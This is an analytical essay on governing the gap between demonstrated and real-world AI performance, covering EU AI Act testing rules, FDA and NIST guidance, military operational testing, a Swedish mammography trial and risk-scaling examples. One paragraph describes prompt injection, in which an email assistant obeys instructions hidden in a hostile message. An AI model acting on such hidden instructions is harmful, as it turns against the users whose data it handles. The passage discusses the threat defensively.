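Providers need permission to test a system in real conditions before selling it. The Act exempts research before sale, but not real-world tests, according to the copy of the law kept by ETO, a research archive. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, the provider must send a plan to the national authority, obtain approval and register the trial. The trial can last six months, and the provider can extend it once by another six. Participants must first give informed consent, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*. A robot making 50 trips a day would complete about 9,100 in six months. If none fails, the results support a failure rate below about 1 in 3,000.

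If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules this out. This protects companies from slow officials, but a trial can then begin even if no one in government has read the plan. A hospital that hosts such a trial should ask whether the authority replied, because an approval number may make it look as though an expert has examined the trial.

The European Union has also allowed member states to permit such trials for machinery, vehicles and other products regulated mostly by their own sector's rules. These trials must meet many of the same conditions, but not the requirement that people be able to reverse and disregard the system's decisions. The omission is understandable because nobody can reverse a collision, but it makes the other safeguards, such as low speed and a supervisor on site, more important.

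Once the system is in use, the deployer has duties too. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Where the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, monitor the system, and report serious incidents immediately. If it has reason to think normal use presents a serious enough risk, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. An employer must also tell affected workers before using such a system in the workplace.

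Neither Article 9 nor Article 26 expressly requires anyone to measure accuracy at the deployer's site before people rely on the system. The duty to use representative data comes closest. A hospital could follow the system's instructions, keep every log and still use a threshold that suits another hospital's patients rather than its own.

Monitoring has a similar weakness. The provider must collect and analyse data on its system's performance throughout the system's life, but the European Commission's *Article 72* says only that deployers "may" supply those data. Deployers base their own monitoring on the provider's instructions. If the instructions don't mention glass doors, the hospital may not report near misses with them, and the provider may never learn that the instructions need changing. The hospital can avoid this by reporting every near miss to the provider, whether or not the instructions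 require it. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the provider's monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties start.

The 2026 changes do more for companies that build on someone else's AI. If a hospital turns a general chatbot into a high-risk triage system, the hospital can become the provider and take on all of a provider's duties. The original provider must then supply technical documents, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so a buyer should check for this restriction before building anything.

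A provider must also have a written agreement with the companies that supply its models and components, specifying the information and technical access it needs. Breaches can now bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the law, provides for free template contract terms that companies can use voluntarily. The agreement is between the provider and its suppliers, so a hospital that wants the same information has to ask for it in its own contract.

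### American rules for medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell many kinds of medical AI, such as software that reads scans. After sale, its existing rules require manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices. Hospitals must report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days, and a serious injury to the manufacturer.

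These rules work best when a device visibly breaks. If software misses a case of sepsis and the patient dies, the death appears to be due to sepsis alone, and staff may never connect it with the missing alert. Incident reports will so leave out many failures that regularly checking the software against patients' records would find.

In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes to a device together with the device itself. FDA guidance recommends that the plan describe the changes, explain how the company will test them, and assess their effects. The company can then make those changes without a new application. This suits a model that its developer retunes every few months, but the planned tests may still use patients from hospitals other than the one using the model.

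In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use. It asked which measures and data sources people rely on, what should trigger a new evaluation, and how users' behaviour affects results. It also noted that tests on old data don't necessarily predict performance in a changing clinic. The request created no new duties, but the questions suggest that the agency didn't think approval before sale was enough.

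### Voluntary guidance from NIST and Singapore

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, deals more directly with the gap between tests and use than the EU's binding articles do. Its "Measure" section calls for organisations to demonstrate performance in conditions similar to those of deployment (item 2.3), document limits on how well their results generalise beyond the conditions of development (item 2.5), and provide evidence that the system can fail safely when it goes beyond its limits (item 2.6). It also calls for assessors who did not work as front-line developers of the system (item 1.3).

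The framework doesn't define "similar", so a seller could argue that any hospital corridor resembles any other. A buyer can make the word more precise in its contract, for instance by requiring that the tests cover at least 90% of the pairs of conditions that porters recorded in its own corridors over a fortnight.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can do before they release it, keep people accountable for it, and test and monitor it. It also recommends giving agents their own identities. If three agents share one employee's login, the records won't show which one paid the wrong refund or who authorised it.

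In May 2026, researchers, companies and government institutes met in Singapore for an international exchange on AI safety. The meeting led to a consensus report with ten principles for managing agents. Under one of these, "validated deployment", the tests and release criteria should match the agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its work and the range of things it can do. For example, an agent that drafts refunds for a person to approve would need lighter tests than one that issues refunds itself.

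The principle also divides the work. Developers build environments that test an agent's behavior as well as its model's knowledge. Deployers choose the criteria for their own setting and decide how much autonomy to allow. Outside evaluators check the agent in realistic, changing conditions, much as the testing firms did in Singapore's assurance pilot. Because agents and their surroundings change, deployers have to keep reassessing their approval.

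Interactions between agents remain a problem. If a hospital's booking agent negotiates with a transport company's agent, each organisation can test only its own. The agents could double-book ambulances even though both passed their tests. The principle makes testing them together a shared responsibility, but companies may not want to reveal how their agents work. The hospital could make a joint trial a condition of connecting them.

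### A testing office that the sellers don't control

The American military has long had to decide who should test a system under realistic conditions. In the early 1980s the armed services tested the weapons they wanted to buy, and critics in Congress complained that the tests were too easy and the reports too favourable. An officer in charge of a weapons programme had little to gain from a test that might end it. In 1983 Congress therefore created an independent testing office in the Pentagon. Its civilian head, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

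Federal law defines operational testing as a field test by typical military users under realistic combat conditions. A major weapons programme can't go beyond low-rate production until it has completed such testing, and computer models or simulations alone don't count. The manufacturer's employees can take part only in work they would also do in combat. A hospital testing a robot could adopt the same rule and let the seller's engineer help during the trial only as much as they will afterwards. A robot that needs a handler would then fail the trial unless the hospital had agreed to pay for one.

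Realistic testing can stop a programme even after heavy spending. In 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, an army anti-aircraft gun that had cost about $1.8 billion, because tests showed it was too little better than existing weapons.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and to end its contractor support. In his memorandum he argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and slowed the delivery of weapons, and he estimated that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Each service also has its own operational testers, so there may have been some duplication. But those testers belong to the services that want the weapons, and Congress created the office because of that conflict of interest.

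The cuts show that an office can keep its legal independence but lose much of its ability to carry out checks, though they don't prove that any weapon has become worse. The law requires the director to have "sufficient" staff but gives no number, much as Utah's contract with Doctronic lists measures but sets no pass marks. The Secretary of Defense, who receives the office's findings, could therefore decide how many people were available to produce them.

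A hospital's testers are in the same position if the executive who wants a system also sets their budget. When the board approves the purchase, it could fix the testing budget, for example at 5% of the contract price, and have the testers send their results to both the board and the executive. An executive who wanted to cut the tests would then have to ask the board.

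## Deciding how much governance effort this gap deserves

A testing budget of 5% of the contract price would be wasteful for some systems and far too small for others. Money spent on testing also can't go to security, privacy or training. An organisation therefore has to decide how much the gap between demonstrated performance and dependable use matters compared with its other problems with AI. People who call the gap the central governance challenge imply that it should usually come first.

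### The case for putting the gap first

The best argument for this view is that other safeguards need information about use. A hospital can't decide how many nurses should check alerts until it knows how many alerts its own patients will trigger. It also can't set a sensible pass mark in a contract, or state the risk honestly in a consent form, until someone has measured how the system behaves on site. But developers gather most of their evidence before use, and the harm comes afterwards. Outsiders had to measure results in real hospitals and clinics to learn how poorly Epic's first sepsis model ranked patients and how little Penda Health's tool changed patients' health.

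*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that many of the most serious failures in deployed systems are hard to notice and also weaken people's ability to catch later errors. It uses the term "calibration debt" for a growing mismatch between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance the evidence supports. Suppose an accountant checks every figure that an AI system extracts in the first month, but only one in ten by the sixth. If the system's error rate stays at 2%, the number of errors that get past the accountant rises from zero to 18 per 1,000 figures. A demonstration can't reveal this decline in checking, because its audience is new to the system and paying attention. However, the paper is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how common such failures are.

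*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of language models that help run heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Only four papers reported pilots in real buildings, and two of those described the same office, so there were three pilots in all. No paper reported sustained use under routine conditions. The reviewers classed 63 of the studies as research only, three as close to ready for industry, and none as ready now.

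In the office pilot, a language model adjusted the temperature settings and cut energy use by 47.9%, but the pilot ran for only about seven and a half weeks, too short to cover every season. Of the 15 studies on controlling equipment, 12 used only simulations. That matters because a good result in one setting may not carry over to another. In another study, researchers raised a model's accuracy at diagnosing faults in air-handling units from 29.5% to nearly 100% on a standard benchmark, but had to retrain it for chillers.

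Neubauer and colleagues searched one database of peer-reviewed work, up to March 2026, and a single reviewer classified the papers. Companies may use such systems every day without publishing anything, so the count shows a shortage of public evidence, but not that the systems are rarely used or would fail. A building manager who wants to buy one still has little evidence beyond the seller's word.

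Safeguards depend on information about how an AI system behaves in use, but that dependence alone doesn't make getting the information the central challenge of governance. A hospital's safeguards also depend on electricity, which is so rarely missing that nobody calls it the central challenge of hospital governance. Information about a system's behavior in use deserves priority where a decision needs it and nobody has it. That seems to be common, but nobody has counted how often the lack of this information causes harm.

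### Harm from systems that work exactly as shown

An image generator may work as well for customers as it did in the demonstration and still do harm. Bengio and colleagues list scams, blackmail and intimate images of people who never consented among the documented misuses of general-purpose AI, though they say systematic data on how often these happen are limited. The buyer's purpose can also be bad. Suppose an employer buys software that reads staff messages to predict who will join a union. If it is right 90% of the time in the demonstration but 60% in the office, closing the gap would make matters worse.

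Defenders of the claim can reply that users are part of the operating environment, so a malicious user is one more condition that nobody tested. This reply works for some cases, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the system will read. An email assistant that handled ordinary messages well in a demonstration may obey hidden instructions in a hostile message once it is in use. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend enforcing permissions outside the model. A tester can check this enforcement before release, just as they can check a coding agent's access to a database.

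The reply fails for the union software because the problem there is the intended user. Widening "the gap" to include bad purposes would make it cover every harm AI can do, and calling it central would no longer help anyone set priorities. An organisation should first decide whether it ought to pursue a purpose at all, and pay for tests only if it should.

### Risks that exist before deployment

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. This danger depends on what a model can do, regardless of where it is used. Staged release is a poor way to learn about it because the first failure could be catastrophic.

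Developers and governments can do a good deal about biological weapons, but a hospital that buys a summariser can do almost nothing. The claim is about organisations that adopt AI, so this objection limits it more than refutes it. Even the developers faced a version of the gap, because they had to decide whether to add safeguards when their tests were inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for proof can leave society exposed to serious harm. Adding safeguards before the evidence was conclusive seems right because the possible harm is so large.

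Adopters have other risks to manage. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey, asked which AI risks organisations were working to reduce. Some, such as inaccuracy and unintended actions, are closely tied to the gap. Others included cyberattacks, privacy, copyright and job losses. If a law firm's chatbot is accurate but leaks clients' secrets, the firm should fix the leak first.

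### What waiting costs

Checking an AI system takes time, and patients can lose out in the meantime. The clearest example comes from breast screening in Sweden, which invites most eligible women every 18 months to two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening with AI support. The AI sorted mammograms by whether they needed one reader or two, and helped the radiologists spot cancers.

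| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women assigned and analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that came to light after a clear screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

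These rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, or 76 more. But only about 11 fewer cancers came to light after a clear screening with AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer such cancers to 18% more, just inside the 20% increase that the researchers had set as their limit. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding additional cancers, some of which may have been growing too slowly to do much harm. Only longer follow-up can show whether fewer women die. Finding more cancers with less work and no more false alarms is still a real benefit.

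At these rates, a programme that screens 100,000 women a year would find about 140 more cancers with AI, so each year of delay would postpone about 140 diagnoses. Gommers also said that easing radiologists' workload might shorten patients' waiting times, according to the medical journal AJMC.

Several things probably allowed the benefit to appear in routine screening, though the trial can't separate their effects. Screening is one narrow task, repeated on similar images. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The researchers tested the AI in the screening service itself, so they didn't have to guess from stored images how it would perform there. They could also count missed cancers, because many of these become apparent within two years. A hospital that uses AI to detect sepsis has no such record of the cases that everyone missed. The result may not transfer to a programme where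 only one radiologist reads each mammogram, since there is no second reading to save.

The trial is a good argument against waiting for perfect evidence, but not for skipping checks, because it was itself a check. Half the women had AI-supported screening during the trial. The full results appeared nearly five years after the first women joined, but the findings on detection and workload came out earlier. A health service could have used those earlier findings to expand its use of AI cautiously while the researchers continued to count missed cancers.

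### What the pilot-failure statistics measure

People often support the claim with surveys in which most company AI projects fail. The best-known figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from a project at MIT. *MIT report* (Estrada, 2025), a newsletter for finance chiefs, gave it as "95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing". According to Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025), investors treated the report as an indictment of AI as a whole, which went further than the research did.

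Challapally and colleagues interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. They estimated that 60% of organisations had evaluated AI tools built for a particular task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had implemented one successfully. The 95% without a successful implementation includes 40% that never evaluated such a tool and another 40% that evaluated one but never piloted it. Of the organisations that ran a pilot, a quarter succeeded, compared with about four-fifths for general-purpose chatbots.

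"Success" meant that users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The published interview questions cover budgets, barriers, returns and job cuts, but none are about injuries, incidents or other harm. A tool's success or failure by this definition therefore doesn't show whether it was safe. The report also describes its figures as only "directionally accurate". It does contain some evidence that demonstrations oversell usefulness. One chief information officer had seen dozens that year and thought one or two of the products were "genuinely useful".

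Other surveys measure how many AI projects reach production. S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) found that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI projects before production rose from 17% to 42% in a year. Deloitte found that only 25% of respondents had moved at least 40% of their pilots into production. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* explains that the often-repeated 80% failure rate comes from research that RAND cited. For its own study, RAND interviewed 65 experts about the causes of failure.

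More recent figures on profit are less bleak than the MIT headline. In the McKinsey survey, 37% of respondents said AI had added to their organisation's operating profit, and 80% said it had made them personally more productive, though neither figure measures safety.

A higher completion rate can even reflect worse governance. A company that cancels a pilot because the system made dangerous errors has governed it well, but the cancellation adds to the failure rate. Evolv's weapons scanners went into regular use in schools, so a survey of this kind would have counted them as a success.

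The S&P Global survey is more useful for judging whether attention to risk keeps companies from finishing projects. Companies that abandoned fewer projects were over ten percentage points more likely to consider compliance and risk when choosing what to build. Considering speed of delivery made no apparent difference. This doesn't prove that checks help, since well-run companies may be better at both managing risk and finishing projects, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that checks are what cause projects to be abandoned.

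### Matching effort to risk

Kasneci and Kasneci propose that systems take low-risk actions automatically, ask a person to confirm medium-risk ones, and need independent verification for high-risk ones. Neubauer and colleagues similarly separate a model that advises an operator from one that could shut down emergency ventilation by itself. Both scales are mainly about how much authority a system has. An organisation also has to consider how many people the system could affect and how far its use will be from the conditions of its tests. A rough calculation brings these together:

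harm not ruled out per year = uses per year × highest plausible failure rate × share of failures that nobody catches or reverses in time × harm per failure

The failure rate an organisation can justify depends on how close the intended setting is to the test conditions. If nobody has tested the system in anything like that setting, the organisation cannot justify a specific figure and should assume a high one.

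In two invented examples, a hospital's administrators want software that summarises their meetings, and a railway company wants a robot that guides passengers through a busy station.

| | Meeting summariser | Station robot |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | An hour of wasted work | A broken hip |
| Reversibility | People who were at the meeting correct nine errors in ten | Nobody can undo a fall |
| People exposed | 40 staff, who read 10,000 summaries a year | 1,000 passers-by a day |
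| Tests so far | 100 of the hospital's own meetings, with serious errors in four summaries | 3,000 encounters in a hotel lobby, with no collisions |
| Highest plausible failure rate | About 9% | 1 in 1,000, if the station were like the lobby |
| Harm not ruled out | About 90 wasted hours a year | About 365 collisions a year |

These are upper limits, and the real harm may be far smaller. For the summariser, even the upper limit is tolerable if the software saves each of the 40 staff a few hours a year. Another test would waste money, because no likely result would change the decision. The hospital needs to name an owner for the software, link each summary to its transcript, and check perhaps 20 summaries a month. It should also make sure the software can't send or delete anything.

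The railway company can't accept its upper limit. At that rate, if one collision in 100 broke a bone, three or four people a year would be seriously hurt. A station also has running children and trailing suitcases, so the true rate could be higher than the upper limit from the hotel results. The company needs a written description of the station's conditions, a speed limit that a separate device enforces, deliberate fault tests, and approval from someone with no stake in the project.

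Evidence would accumulate quickly because the robot meets so many people. In a month with an attendant beside it, the robot would have 30,000 encounters. If none ended in a collision or needed the attendant to prevent one, the highest plausible rate would fall to 1 in 10,000, or about 37 collisions a year. Running the robot only at night, when perhaps 20 people pass, would immediately cut the number of people exposed by 98%, but it would also remove most of the reason for having a guide.

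Multiplying can make a rare death look no worse than a great many wasted hours. So where a single failure could kill or seriously injure someone, the organisation should require a stop control, an independent reviewer and a staged release, however small the calculated total. The reviewer should also supply the estimates, rather than the team that wants the system.

The governance effort needed changes with the use, even if the software stays the same. Suppose a doctor at the hospital starts using the meeting summariser for discharge letters. An error could now mean a wrong drug dose instead of a wasted hour, and the patient reading the letter can't correct it as someone who attended a meeting could correct its summary. The test on 100 meetings provides no evidence about doses, so the hospital should block this use until it has tested the software on discharge letters.
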